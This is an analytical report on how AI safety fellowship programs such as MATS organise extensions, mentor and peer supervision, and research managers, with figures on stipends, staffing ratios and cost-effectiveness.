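The scholars who started at MATS in January 2025 had applied to a program with an optional four-month extension, according to MATS. For the next cohort, in summer 2025, MATS offered extensions of 6 to 12 months. It based extension decisions mainly on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the research plan, and no longer listed outside funding as a criterion.

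| | Spring 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 4 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Scholars | 36 | 70 to 80 in recent cohorts |
| Applicants accepted | 72% | About 80% |
| Share of the main cohort continuing | 57% | About 75% |
| Funding | Mostly outside grants | Arranged by MATS |
| Basis for selection | Endorsement, research plan, outside funding | Endorsement and a strong project |

According to MATS, 80% of scholars who apply for an extension are accepted. The 75% in its call for summer 2026 is a share of all scholars, so both figures can be true if about 94% of scholars apply. In winter 2023-24, only 50 of 63 scholars (79%) applied. The extension has therefore become the normal next step at MATS, and most of the change since 2024 comes from more scholars applying. In a later call, for autumn 2026, MATS promises that over 80% of fellows receive an extension.

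When MATS arranges the funding itself, scholars don't have to apply for a grant in the middle of their research, but MATS loses the outside opinion it valued in 2024. Reviewers who don't know whose plan they are reading can replace some of that, but a funder risks its own money and can compare MATS scholars with other applicants.

The extension now costs more in stipends than the main phase. Scholars in the winter 2027 main phase will receive $19,200 for 12 weeks. According to MATS, they can receive $7,680 a month in the extension, or $46,080 for six months and $92,160 for a year. If three quarters of a cohort stay for six months and nobody stays longer, the extension accounts for 64% of stipend spending. These figures exclude housing and computing.

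As programs grow, successive extensions also overlap. If three quarters of 300 scholars a year continue, between about 110 and 225 people will be in the extension at any time, depending on whether they stay for six months or a year. A mentor who took three new scholars twice a year and kept two from each group for a full year would always have four extension scholars. Even half an hour a week for each would take two hours a week that could have gone to a new scholar. Longer extensions help people finish their work, but they use some of the mentor time that other layers of supervision are supposed to free up.

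By May 2026 MATS was hiring two program managers to run the extension alongside its Extension Lead. The job notice, MATS's *Extension Program Manager* (2026), lists a salary of £75,000 to £130,000 a year. The program managers will handle onboarding and departures, run workshops, coordinate reviewers, track what happens to scholars, and help research managers hand scholars over to each other. Research managers will keep the individual relationships. Many of these duties address complaints from 2024, but scholars will have one more person to know about. A scholar should take a stipend problem to the program manager and a stalled paper to the research manager, but it is less clear whom to see when the paper has stalled because the scholar is worried about money.

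The notice says that extension scholars typically leave with at least one publication at a major machine learning conference and their next job or position lined up, but it gives no numbers. Newer figures cover all alumni, including those who never entered an extension. In August 2026, MATS reported that 75% of alumni who had graduated before that year worked in AI safety or security. No later extension appears to have a published follow-up as detailed as the one for spring 2024.

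Other programs publish much less about their extensions. In a recent Pivotal cohort, 70% of those who applied for extension funding received it, for up to six months, according to Pivotal Research's *AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*, a notice for its program in early 2026. That is close to the MATS acceptance rate, but without the number of applicants or any outcomes, readers can tell little about how the extensions went. MATS may lengthen its program again. In an appeal for funds for 2026 and beyond, Kidd said MATS wanted to launch a residency of one to two years.

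### Extra time, selection and management

An extension could produce good results for at least three reasons: scholars have more time, MATS picks those who were already doing well, and a research manager keeps them on track. A program deciding what to copy needs to know how much each contributes. Extra time costs tens of thousands of dollars per scholar, a manager shared among many scholars costs less, and selection alone doesn't make scholars more capable.

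The difference between scholars who continue and those who don't mixes these together:

> observed difference = effect of extra time and funding + effect of management + difference that existed already

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 55% of the 36 extension scholars publish a paper, compared with 30% of the 27 who left after the main phase. Selection could explain some of that 25-point gap, because mentors endorsed the 36 partly for their promising projects. If 45% of the 36 would have published anyway, by working in the evenings or in their next job, the extension added 10 points, and some of those may be due to the research manager. MATS followed up only the spring 2024 scholars who continued, so even the raw comparison is impossible for that cohort.

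One later source compares the two groups, though not reliably. An unsigned analysis of MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 divides respondents by the last phase they attended. Among those from the summer 2024 program, 83% of those who had continued into the extension reported a publication, against 64% of those who had not. For winter 2024-25, the figures were 75% and 70%. Each group had between 10 and 20 people, answering was voluntary, and the analysis counted missing answers as a no. It also lists everyone who had just entered the summer 2025 extension as working at a frontier lab, which is hard to believe. At most, the figures suggest that the difference in publication rates may be smaller than one would expect from several months of extra work.

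Comparing one year with another is also an unreliable way to tell whether longer extensions help. The share of applicants admitted to the main program fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. If recent extension scholars publish more than those of 2024, longer extensions may be helping them, or MATS may be starting with stronger researchers.

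MATS could study the extension's effect by comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar, so a large difference in their later work would probably come from the extension. A cohort the size of summer 2025, which had 98 scholars according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, would have only about 18 rejections, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts. It would also have to follow up with rejected applicants, who have less reason to respond.

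Such a comparison would still not separate the effect of management from that of extra time, because everyone in the extension gets both. To separate them, MATS would have to vary the management among scholars it had already accepted, for example by giving half of them weekly meetings and letting the others book meetings when they wanted. In a cohort of 80, if about half would normally publish, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least around 30 percentage points. It could miss a smaller benefit that would easily be worth a manager's salary. Ratings from scholars would give a quicker answer, but they would measure how helpful the meetings felt, which is the only evidence so far for MATS's finding about managers in the extension.

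## Weekly mentor meetings, project teams and peer groups

A scholar who meets a mentor for one hour of a 40-hour week works the other 39 hours without one, though a research manager may meet with them for another half hour or hour. For most problems that come up between meetings, such as a crashing script, the nearest help is another scholar. Programs can put everyone in the same office and let scholars help each other informally, or they can assign several scholars to one project so that helping each other is part of the work.

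### One stream's week

The Alignment Research Group at New York University (NYU), which mentored in the winter 2023-24 cohort, told applicants that each mentor would probably lead a separate project with a small team of scholars, and that the team would meet the mentor for one hour a week. The group also planned occasional one-to-one meetings and "all hands" meetings for the whole stream. Mentors promised detailed comments on drafts and aimed to answer Slack messages within 48 hours. According to MATS, the group also expected mentors and scholars to help with each other's projects when useful.

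Suppose Ines and Paul, the invented scholars from the 2023 pilot, now share a project in such a stream. On Monday, Paul's grading script fails. Ines wrote half of it and finds the fault in ten minutes, whereas the mentor might not have answered a message until Wednesday. On Wednesday, the team uses its hour with the mentor to decide whether to test a second model. At Thursday's all-hands meeting, a scholar from another project mentions a set of labeled responses that would save them a week.

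Scholars reported a median of two hours a week with their mentors that winter, but MATS didn't separate shared time from individual time. Three teammates who each reported two hours may have been in the same meetings, so the earlier estimate that the mentors' saved hours could support six or seven more scholars may be too low for streams that work in teams.

Each scholar also gets less of the meeting. An hour split evenly among three scholars gives each 20 minutes, but a scholar whose part of the project is going well may get five. This may be one reason scholars in one winter stream asked for individual meetings.

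Scholars without a shared project relied on whoever was available. One had a remote mentor who, in the last two or three weeks, met them for only 20 to 30 minutes a week, mostly to hear progress updates. The mentor gave almost no help on Slack but introduced the scholar to people who did. An introduction takes a mentor a few minutes and can replace many hours of advice if the mentor knows the right person.

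Most of the cohort lived and worked at Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley. One scholar liked having the others nearby but sometimes found it a little too much. One mentor called the place good for informal conversation but "not great for work", and another was less productive there, probably because of interruptions. Programs that want scholars living and working together to help each other have to accept some interruptions.

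MATS also arranged ways for scholars to meet outside their streams. Weekly lightning talks gave them low-stakes practice at presenting. Strategy discussions took place in random groups, which helped one scholar meet more of the cohort. Scholars organized some events themselves, including a round of speed meetings. By the end of the ten weeks, the median scholar had gained five potential collaborators and five people they could ask for professional advice, including researchers outside the cohort. Scholars who took part remotely gained fewer contacts of both kinds.

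### How programs divide the work among mentors, teams and staff

LASR Labs has gone furthest in making scholars depend on each other, with each team sharing a supervisor and a paper. In its call for the winter 2027 program, it contrasts this with programs built around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration. For summer 2026, it looked for applicants who liked teamwork "with an emphasis on group accountability", so teammates do some of the follow-up that a research manager does elsewhere. Program staff also provide support and management.

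In Pivotal's summer 2026 program, each scholar met one-to-one with their mentor every week and received weekly support from a research manager on scoping, obstacles and careers. Pivotal describes the rest of the cohort as about 25 peers working on adjacent problems in the same London office. These peers may know the method a scholar is using, but they are less likely than LASR teammates to know the scholar's code.

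GovAI, which researches AI governance, runs a similar fellowship for people who study policy. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* pairs each scholar with a supervisor for weekly meetings, and research managers help scholars choose their projects. Scholars also comment on each other's unfinished work at regular meetings, according to GovAI's job notice *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*.

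| Program | Length | Who shares a project | Mentor contact | Help from staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, then an extension for most | Depends on the stream | At least an hour a week | Research manager |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | 3 or 4 scholars | One supervisor for the team | Support and management |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | Individual scholar with a mentor | One-to-one every week | Research manager, weekly |
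| GovAI | 12 weeks | Individual scholar with a supervisor | Weekly meeting | Research managers |
| ERA | 10 weeks | Individual scholar with a mentor | One mentor for each scholar | Research manager for each scholar |

SPAR's scholars work remotely, so they have no officemates to ask for help. At the other extreme, teams in the Anthropic researchers' stream at MATS meet every day without their mentors, which probably makes them as similar to an ordinary research group as any of these arrangements.

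Teams save mentor time per scholar, but they may not save any per paper. Suppose a supervisor spends one hour a week on each project. A team of four then takes one hour a week, while four scholars on separate projects take four. But those four scholars might write four papers, so each paper would still take one hour a week. Teams therefore help a program that mainly aims to train people, but they help a mentor who mainly wants results only if the four write a better paper together or finish one that a single scholar could not.

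LASR Labs teams had three papers in the main program of the 2025 NeurIPS conference, and the organizers chose one of them for a talk. Without knowing how many teams submitted papers, we can't compare this record with that of programs in which scholars work alone.

### How scholars rate their peers

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 82% called their peers either the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship.

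Slightly more alumni got something substantial from their peers than from their mentors, a difference of about seven people (59 against 52). This doesn't show that alumni valued peers more than mentors, because MATS combined the top two ratings. Someone who rated mentorship as by far the most valuable part and peers as merely significant is counted equally for both.

The winter 2023-24 survey shows more clearly what scholars valued most. Of the 61 respondents MATS mentions, about 23 (38%) named mentorship and about 19 (31%) named their cohort of peers. Another 15 did not name a most valuable part.

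Both results make sense if mentors vary more than peers do. Everyone in a cohort has much the same peers, but only some have a mentor with plenty of time. MATS found that the mentors who were less valuable to alumni were generally very short of time or less experienced at mentoring. The most valuable mentors had more time and experience, and several were safety researchers at companies that train the largest AI models. A scholar with a disappointing mentor could still have had a good summer because of their peers.

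Peers can't necessarily do a mentor's job. For one alumnus, the most valuable part of MATS was quickly absorbing how experienced alignment researchers see the world. That came mostly from mentorship and partly from contact with other experienced people, and early-career peers can't offer much of it. Another alumnus had learned about the field from seminars, peers, mentors and people at parties, and found it hard to say who had taught them what. Rating mentorship and peers separately probably makes their contributions look more distinct than participants found them.

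Peers can also remain useful after the program. Of the alumni who replied, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection that MATS asked about. One who had since worked independently called the work "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the connections had made a great difference. Still, 46% said they would have benefited from more connections to collaborators, and 39% from job recommendations.

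People who have stayed in touch with their cohort are probably more willing to answer a survey from the program, which would raise the rating for peers in particular, though at least one respondent said that MATS had made them feel they did not belong in the AI safety community. Most of these alumni also took part before MATS had research managers, so they may have turned to peers for help that a manager now gives.

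### What university studies say about direct contact with the professor

University laboratories have used layered supervision for much longer than AI safety programs have. An undergraduate who joins a research group often works with a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher (a "postgraduate" in this literature), who answers to the professor. Researchers call the three of them a triad, which is closed if all three deal with each other directly and open if the undergraduate and the professor don't.

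Postgraduates are useful as the middle layer because students may ask them questions that they would not ask a professor for fear of looking foolish. *The Undergraduate–Postgraduate–Faculty Triad* (Dolan and Johnson, 2010), an in-depth study of a single research group, found that undergraduates considered the postgraduates more approachable than the professor who ran the group.

In *A Social Capital Perspective on the Mentoring of Undergraduate Life Science Researchers*, Aikens, Sadselia and colleagues (2016) used a national sample to test whether students with postgraduate mentors also benefited from direct contact with the professor. Students mentored only by postgraduates reported good outcomes, but those who also dealt directly with the professor reported better ones. Students in closed triads, where the student, postgraduate and professor all dealt directly with one another, reported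 the largest gains in thinking and working like a scientist.

*Race and Gender Differences in Undergraduate Research Mentoring Structures and Research Outcomes* seems to describe the same survey in more detail. The researchers showed students diagrams of eight possible triads and asked which one matched their own. Of the 842 students from more than 50 universities who completed the survey, 83% chose the open or the closed triad. The researchers analyzed 680 of these students, 237 in open triads and 443 in closed ones.

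Students in closed triads tended to identify more strongly as scientists, to have produced more work (from local talks to coauthored manuscripts) and to have become more interested in a PhD. How often students interacted with the professor and how well they got on accounted for most of the difference in who reported a closed triad. The average student had contact with the professor about once a week.

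Men were also more likely than women to have direct contact, with 72% in closed triads compared with 61% of women. The researchers describe men as about 1.7 times more likely to be in one, but that figure is an odds ratio, which makes the gap sound larger than it is. Women got on with their professors about as well as men did but saw them less often. The survey can't show whether the professors or the students caused this. The gap in contact is a reason for AI safety programs to guarantee every scholar a regular meeting rather than rely on scholars to ask for one.

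*Direct Ties to a Faculty Mentor Related to Positive Outcomes* (Joshi, Aikens and Dolan, 2019) extended the earlier analysis to include students who worked with a professor and no postgraduate. In a sample of more than 1,000 undergraduates, these students did about as well as students in triads who had direct contact with the professor on confidence in their scientific abilities, scientific identity and productivity. Both groups did better than students in triads who lacked that contact. Students who dealt with both a professor and a postgraduate had higher gains in thinking and working like a scientist. Career intentions were unrelated to the mentoring structure, although the earlier analysis had found that plans to do a PhD were related to it.

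The three studies give some support for adding a layer of supervision while keeping the mentor's own meeting with the scholar, but they compared students at one point in time and did not assign anyone to a structure. Professors may spend more time with students who already have experience or seem promising, and those students would probably have reported better outcomes anyway. Nearly all the outcomes were also self-reported.

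AI safety scholars also differ from these undergraduates. In winter 2023-24, 28% of the MATS cohort had a PhD or were working on one, so many of the scholars would have been the postgraduates in such a study. A postgraduate in a laboratory also knows the research, which a research manager may not. The closest match in AI safety is a mentor who has scholars work with a postdoc from his group. The programs in the table all give scholars direct contact with a mentor. The studies give these programs a reason to keep that contact, but don't show how short the meetings can safely become.

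*Mentoring Structures and the Types of Support Provided to Early-Year Undergraduate Researchers* is based on interviews with 24 students in their first two years at one university. Most dealt with both a professor and postgraduates, and received different kinds of support from each. The study recommends that programs make everyone's role clear. It also cites earlier research in which some postgraduates pressed undergraduates to work long hours or made them feel their low status. A senior scholar who directs newer ones could do the same, and a mentor who sees them only at weekly meetings might not notice.

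### Can one mentor supervise a team as well as individuals?

The triad studies contain little about peers on the same level. *Exploring Team-Based Undergraduate Research to Expand Opportunities* (Wylie, Prybutok and Pozzo, 2026) describes a chemical engineering laboratory at the University of Washington that was short of mentors, as the AI safety programs are. Fourteen undergraduates wanted to do research, and only four graduate students were available to mentor them. The laboratory formed two teams of five and one of four. Each team met its graduate mentor and the professor for an hour a week and could see the mentor at other times when necessary.

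The professor therefore spent three hours a week in meetings with 14 students, or about 13 minutes per student. Wylie and colleagues report that mentors had much less to do than when they supervised each student on a separate project. This is their own impression after one term in their laboratory, since they did not record anyone's hours.

Wylie and colleagues also surveyed the department, and 29 students who had been mentored and 11 graduate mentors responded. Students' ratings of their experience weren't clearly related to how many others their mentor supervised, how often they met the mentor, or how often they worked with peers. The researchers conclude that teams would be just as beneficial as one-to-one mentoring. But with only 29 students, the survey could have missed even a fairly large difference. Only three of the students saw their mentor less than once or twice a week, so the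 survey can't show what happens when students rarely see their mentor. Because it was anonymous, it also couldn't distinguish students in the laboratory's teams from the others.

Two of the patterns that Wylie and colleagues found matter for AI safety teams. The students who least agreed that they knew what was expected of them all met their peers once a month or less. Teammates may explain what a mentor forgot to mention. Students with more peers on their project also felt they had less say over its direction and methods, and students who had a say in these rated their mentors higher. The researchers acknowledge that the students with less autonomy might all have had the same mentor. They also compared several hundred pairs of questions, so a few patterns would have appeared by chance.

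The three graduate students who had mentored teams all preferred team mentoring. Those who had only mentored individuals were less sure. One said the work they gave undergraduates was typically a job for one person, and another thought that students who struggled to find time and energy would do better working directly on a graduate student's research. Wylie and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they advise against giving a team a project that its members can't divide into parallel tasks. A team can easily split up the work of testing five language models for the same fault, but if the project is a proof, or an experiment in which each step depends on the last, one member may do the work while the others watch.

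Teams can also mix levels of experience. The editorial *Engaging Undergraduates in Publishable Research* describes "laddered" teams in psychology, each with an experienced student, an intermediate student, and an assistant new to the laboratory. The two psychologists who developed the model write in *Undergraduate Research Teams That Build Bridges, Produce Publishable Research* that they mentor 9 to 15 students a year this way. About half of the students go on to graduate school, and the pair publish with students about every other year. They are describing their own method and had no comparison group.

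A ten-week program has no senior students to help newcomers, because everyone arrives and leaves together. MATS could give this role to extension scholars who stay for 6 to 12 months, since they overlap with at least one new cohort. An extension scholar who has already built the tools for a project could answer a newcomer's technical questions better than most research managers. Pairing the two early would also address the complaint from 2024 that new scholars were too late in meeting the person whose work they were extending. However, the extension scholar would lose research time and might reasonably want authorship in return.

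### Conflict, unequal work and shared mistakes

A team of four has six pairs of people who need to get along. In winter 2023-24, a research manager had to step in for one MATS group, and one scholar praised a mentor for dealing with team dynamics as well as technical design. In both cases, someone outside the team had to spend time on how its members worked together, which offsets some of the mentor time that teams save. Conflict also does more damage between coauthors than between office neighbors, who can move desks, because coauthors still have to finish the paper together.

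The University of Washington teams wrote a contract at the start, based on a template they could change. The research manager from MARS recommends the same for AI safety researchers. Teammates find it easier to agree on who will be first author, or what happens if someone falls behind, before they know who will be worse off under the rule.

Unequal contributions are harder for a mentor to see when the whole team shares a weekly hour. The mentor mostly hears from whoever talks most, who may not have done most of the work. One MATS mentor thought one or two of their scholars were hidden talents held back by poor communication. Such a scholar could easily look idle in a team meeting. The mentor may then write them a weaker reference, and readers of a paper with four authors won't be able to tell who designed the experiment.

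In the Washington laboratory, each student had to add their own contributions to the team's report every term. An AI safety team could do this every week in a few lines, which would give the mentor something specific to ask about. The occasional one-to-one meetings in the NYU stream would also help, because a scholar can use them to mention that they or a teammate has stopped working.

Peers may also be too kind. One scholar asked MATS's community manager whether to be positive or realistic when discussing other scholars' projects. People who live and work together for ten weeks have good reasons to be positive, but a scholar who hears only encouragement from peers may believe that a weak project is going well.

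Even frank peers can't correct a mistake they all make. Ines uses Paul's instructions for labeling responses. If those instructions wrongly count a model as abandoning its answer whenever it apologizes to the user, both of them will make that error, and their agreement will look like evidence that the labels are right.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let some share of mistakes be ones that everybody on the team would overlook, and assume that team members check for the rest independently:

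> mistakes that survive = shared blind spots + (1 − shared blind spots) × (chance that one scholar misses any other mistake)^(number of scholars)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a scholar working alone misses 30% of mistakes. Four scholars with no shared blind spots would together miss fewer than 1%. But if the whole team would overlook 20% of mistakes, and each scholar misses one in eight of the remaining mistakes, then one scholar still misses 30%, while four together miss just over 20%, and teammates beyond the second person add almost nothing.

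Scholars in the same program are likely to share blind spots, since many have read the same introductory material and a mentor tends to choose people with similar interests. In winter 2023-24, 52% of the final presentations at MATS involved interpretability research, and MATS planned to broaden its mix of research. Talks to the whole cohort help most when the audience includes people from other fields, who don't make the same assumptions.

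A mentor can catch some of these mistakes in a short meeting, but a team will usually spend that meeting on its disagreements. Ines and Paul would never raise their labels, because neither sees a problem with them. The mentor would have to ask for ten randomly chosen labeled responses and read them.

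## Research managers as an occupation, 2025 to 2026

By late 2026, research management had become a job with published salary ranges and several competing employers. MATS's team page lists 28 research managers, at least eight of them in London, where MATS had two in spring 2024. The page also lists three other members of the research team without job titles.

### What managers do all week

Cameron Holmes, who managed scholars in London in 2025, met each of them for about 30 minutes a week. They went over progress and wellbeing, planned experiments, set goals for the next week, and worked out what to ask the mentor. In *About my Job*, Holmes estimates that he spent roughly another hour per scholar on follow-up, which included commenting on drafts, tidying meeting notes for mentors, helping with grant and job applications, and sorting out logistical problems. This time was spread unevenly,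 and some scholars wanted little more than a short check-in.

Another former London manager, who prefers the name "research coach", says mentors spend 30 minutes a week with each scholar by default. Holmes spent about three times as long on each scholar as a mentor who kept to that default. The default may fit the extension, which was most of Holmes's work in London, better than the main phase, when the minimum is an hour.

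At Holmes's rate, six scholars would take nine hours a week, and even 15 would take only 22 and a half. Managers also have other work. Holmes ran events, set up a catering system, looked for new offices, and helped with hiring. He found these projects less rewarding than working with scholars but thought some of them might have had more impact. In *Research Manager, AI Safety*, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a Massachusetts nonprofit that runs research fellowships, divides a manager's time in advance into 70% research management and 30% program work, such as designing reading groups and choosing speakers.

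MATS has also moved some of the manager's old duties to specialists. In the 2023 pilot, the manager asked every scholar about computing power each week. MATS now has three people who work only on computing, and separate staff for community health and for running the extension. Scholars may still go to their manager first, since Holmes counted help with computing and reimbursements among his tasks.

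To compare their strengths, MATS managers have divided 15 points among four skills. Holmes gave himself six for people management, four for research supervision, three for project management and two for life coaching, which fits his earlier ten years as a technical product manager in finance. He reports that colleagues divided their points very differently, so two scholars with different managers may get quite different help. A manager who lacks a skill can ask a colleague to help, for instance by reviewing a scholar's code, but first has to notice that the scholar needs it.

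### How far managers advise on research

The two London managers divide the work between mentor and manager differently. One, who prefers the title "research coach", says the mentor handles the research and the coach handles everything else. Holmes agrees that research guidance comes mainly from mentors, but he also discussed which experiments to run, whether a direction was feasible, and whether it would help with AI safety. He calls this "pseudo-mentorship" and had more opportunity for it during the extension.

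The managers worked in the same office, so their differences probably reflect their own interests and their scholars' needs more than any rule. For example, the manager who prefers to coach does not enjoy doing research. They may also describe the same kind of conversation differently. A manager who asks what a scholar would conclude from each possible result of an experiment could call that either research advice or planning.

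Holmes got involved partly because he thought support without criticism could do harm. A manager who only encourages a scholar early on may let them spend weeks on uninformative experiments. Pushing back did not come naturally to Holmes, and he had to remind himself that he would fail the scholar by deferring too much.

Jeffrey Heninger, a MATS manager who used to work on fusion, thinks the help a manager should give depends on the scholar. In a recruiting post by MATS, he says some scholars benefit most from discussing their topic in detail, while others need a schedule or need to talk about how hard the program is. Daniel Filan, a senior manager who studied for a PhD in AI, became a coauthor on one of his scholars' papers. Coauthorship rewards a manager for real work on the research, but it also gives them a reason to want the paper finished, even when the scholar would do better to drop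 it.

Employers' job descriptions also leave some overlap between the roles of managers and research supervisors. According to MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), a manager can join a research team in a supporting role. CBAI's managers can advise on methods and data analysis, while mentors and scholars decide the direction. In GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, supervisors are mainly responsible for feedback on the work, and managers for goals, timelines and the scholar's job search. But GovAI also expects managers to comment on research plans and outputs, so a scholar could get two opinions on the same draft. Somebody then has to tell the scholar whose opinion to follow, which on research should normally be the supervisor's.

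### Senior managers and specialists

MATS has added a second tier of supervision above its research managers. According to MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2026), a senior manager starts with a team of three or four research managers and meets each of them weekly. The senior manager also meets the research director or the London director every week to discuss scholars and projects at risk, and passes serious conflicts to the head of the community team.

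When Holmes became a senior manager, he worked with half as many scholars as before and took on questions that other managers could not settle. He also ran a weekly session where the London managers discussed difficult cases. A manager with two or three streams may be facing an absent mentor or a feuding team for the first time, when another manager at the session has already dealt with one.

Senior managers are responsible for their team's results, which MATS measures by scholars' feedback, mentors' feedback, and whether scholars complete their milestones. These measures could discourage the criticism that Holmes thinks scholars need. If a manager persuades a scholar to abandon a weak project in week five, the scholar's research plan will probably be late, and the scholar will probably be unhappy for a while.

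The team page can't show how many of these teams exist. Only one of the 28 managers describes herself as senior, but teams of three or four would need seven to nine senior managers. Some entries probably omit a rank or are out of date.

Managers have also begun to specialize by field. In April 2025, MATS advertised a separate post for technical AI governance, which applies technical knowledge to standards and oversight. By late 2026, at least four of its managers specialized in policy or governance, including a former US diplomat and a former head of an organization that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. Managers with a strong policy background can work from Washington. A scholar writing for officials needs to know what those officials can act on, and an engineer may be no better at judging this than the scholar is.

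Managers at smaller programs specialize too. Pivotal Research sought separate managers for governance, technical safety and biosecurity for its winter 2025 fellowship. ERA's *AI Research Managers* describes a role that might cover technical projects, governance projects or projects that combine the two, and might also include mentoring scholars directly. But according to *Join the Team*, ERA planned to hire only one to three managers for technical and governance work, so each specialist may have no colleague who can take over their scholars.

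### Scholars per manager and pay

Filan puts the number of scholars per MATS manager at "something like 6", but a rough count gives 7 to 10. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026, according to an unsigned admissions analysis by MATS (2026). One or two extension cohorts of 75 continuing alongside them would bring the total to between 195 and 270 scholars for the 28 managers. The ratio that summer would be higher if some of those managers joined later.

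MATS expects a senior manager's team to support between 20 and 64 scholars, depending on what the scholars and mentors need. If four managers shared that work equally, each would support 5 to 16. GovAI assigns each manager 10 to 15 scholars and expects the manager to meet with every scholar weekly. A part-time London post listed in April 2026 as *Research Manager, AI Governance* involves 8 to 14 scholars, according to a machine-written summary that does not name the employer.

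| Post | Scholars per manager | Full-time pay per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pivotal Research, winter 2025 | Not given | £42,000 |
| MATS, April 2025 | Not given | About $100,000 to $171,000, from an hourly rate of $48 to $82 |
| *Research Manager, AI Governance*, April 2026 | 8 to 14 | £58,500 to £70,000 |
| CBAI, 2026 | Not given | $100,000 to $145,000 |
| GovAI, 2026 | 10 to 15 | £83,000 to £105,000 |
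| MATS, for January 2027 | About 6, by Filan's estimate | $130,000 to $180,000, or £85,000 to £130,000 |
| MATS, senior post | Leads one to four managers | Up to $200,000 or £150,000 |

Between the two MATS rounds, the bottom of the Berkeley pay range rose by about 30% and the top by about 6%. MATS may have had to pay more to attract people, or may have stopped hiring at the most junior level. The other figures come from employers with different budgets and requirements, so they don't show a trend in pay. CBAI offers $5,000 to anyone who refers a candidate it hires, which suggests that applicants with the right skills are hard to find.

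### Does a manager add one scholar's worth of research?

Filan makes the most specific recent claim about what managers achieve. He reports that scholars on average estimate they get 18% more done during MATS because of research management. With six scholars, the arithmetic is:

> work added by a manager = 6 scholars × 0.18 = 1.08 scholars' worth

He concludes that a manager adds about as much as an average MATS scholar if the figures can be taken at face value. He is right to be cautious in calling that assumption "plausible but not obvious".

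The 18% is scholars' own estimate of what they would have done without a manager. Filan gives neither the number who answered nor the median, and does not identify the cohort. In winter 2023-24 the corresponding average was 14%, while the same scholars' estimates of extra productive hours came to only about 5% of the main phase. The result changes a lot over that range:

| Average gain per scholar | 6 scholars | 10 scholars | 15 scholars |
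| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 14% | 0.84 | 1.40 | 2.10 |
| 18% | 1.08 | 1.80 | 2.70 |

The columns for 10 and 15 scholars assume that each scholar gains as much when the manager is busier. That can't hold indefinitely, but at 90 minutes per scholar, six scholars take only nine hours of a manager's week. If the whole gain comes from meetings and follow-up, MATS could get more from each manager by assigning them more scholars and fewer internal projects.

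A few scholars can also account for most of an average gain. A former scholar of Heninger's commented on the recruiting post that his management had improved their productivity and later prospects by more than 100%. If one scholar in six doubled their output and the other five gained nothing, the average gain would be 17%. A program that could identify such scholars in advance would need far fewer managers. The winter survey suggests a wider benefit, though, since the median scholar reported a gain of 10%.

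Filan's comparison needs two small corrections. First, his "average MATS scholar" presumably also has a research manager, and so produces 1.18 times as much as a scholar without one. The manager therefore adds 1.08 / 1.18, or about 0.92 of an average scholar. Second, managers have managers too. If a senior manager supports three scholars and leads four managers with six scholars each, the five managers support 27 scholars, not 30. Together, these corrections reduce the figure from 1.08 to about 0.82.

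The 18% also covers only work done during the program. A scholar who learns from a good manager how to plan may stay more productive for years, in which case Filan's figure is too low. But if a manager helps a scholar finish a paper in March instead of June, most of the gain disappears by summer. Nobody seems to have measured which happens more often.

Mentors' ratings of scholars don't suggest that research management is having a growing effect. The average rating was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, according to the admissions analysis by MATS. But mentors may expect more from scholars as the program becomes harder to enter, and all four cohorts came after MATS introduced research management, so the ratings can't show how scholars would have done without managers.

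A manager costs roughly as much as another scholar. In the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS offers each scholar a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. Over a full year, that would come to $156,000, which is near the middle of the salary range for a Berkeley manager. This comparison excludes scholars' housing, meals and travel, and managers' insurance and other benefits.

Even if the 18% figure is right, a manager with six scholars all year is only about as good value as one more scholar. If the manager had six scholars only during three ten-week main phases a year, the gain would be 0.62 of a scholar-year, worth about $97,000 at the same rates. Extension scholars fill much of the time between cohorts, which makes a permanent team of managers easier to justify. But a theorist who needs almost no computing costs little more than $60,000 a year plus living expenses, so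 MATS would do better to admit the theorist than to hire a manager.

Adding a scholar takes mentor time and a manager as well as money. When mentors have no room for more scholars, a program can still improve the work of its current scholars by hiring research managers. But if mentors have good applicants they can't fund, the program may achieve more by spending the money on a stipend.

The comparison also depends on what the manager would otherwise do. If someone who could have produced as much research as an average scholar manages six people instead, the field gains almost nothing on Filan's figures. Filan had decided against a research career, and the London manager who prefers "research coach" dislikes doing research. When people like them, who understand research but don't want to do it, become managers, the field loses much less research. There may not be many of them, since research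 managers are already hard to find.

### Whether managers need research experience

MATS argues in its recruiting post that managers need research experience and knowledge of the field to give useful feedback, and that friendliness and support are not enough. The mentors who asked for more experienced managers in winter 2023-24 would presumably agree. Holmes found that he could often help without understanding the project deeply, because questions about priorities, collaborators and uncertainties apply to nearly any research.

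Both kinds of manager could help Ines, the invented scholar from the earlier examples. A manager who has never run an experiment can still ask which result would change her plan, and she may realize that none would. One with research experience might also notice that she chose her final test after looking at the results. Her mentor could notice this too, but only if she mentions it in their half-hour meeting.

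MATS's hiring criteria for research managers are looser than readers would expect from the argument in its recruiting post. Applicants need a degree in science or social science, or equivalent experience, and two to five years of some mixture of project management, people management, research, policy work and mentoring. A PhD is desirable but not essential. At least 11 of the 28 current managers have one, several of them in subjects such as neuroscience and nanotechnology. The others include a former baseball analyst, an actuary and a structural engineer.

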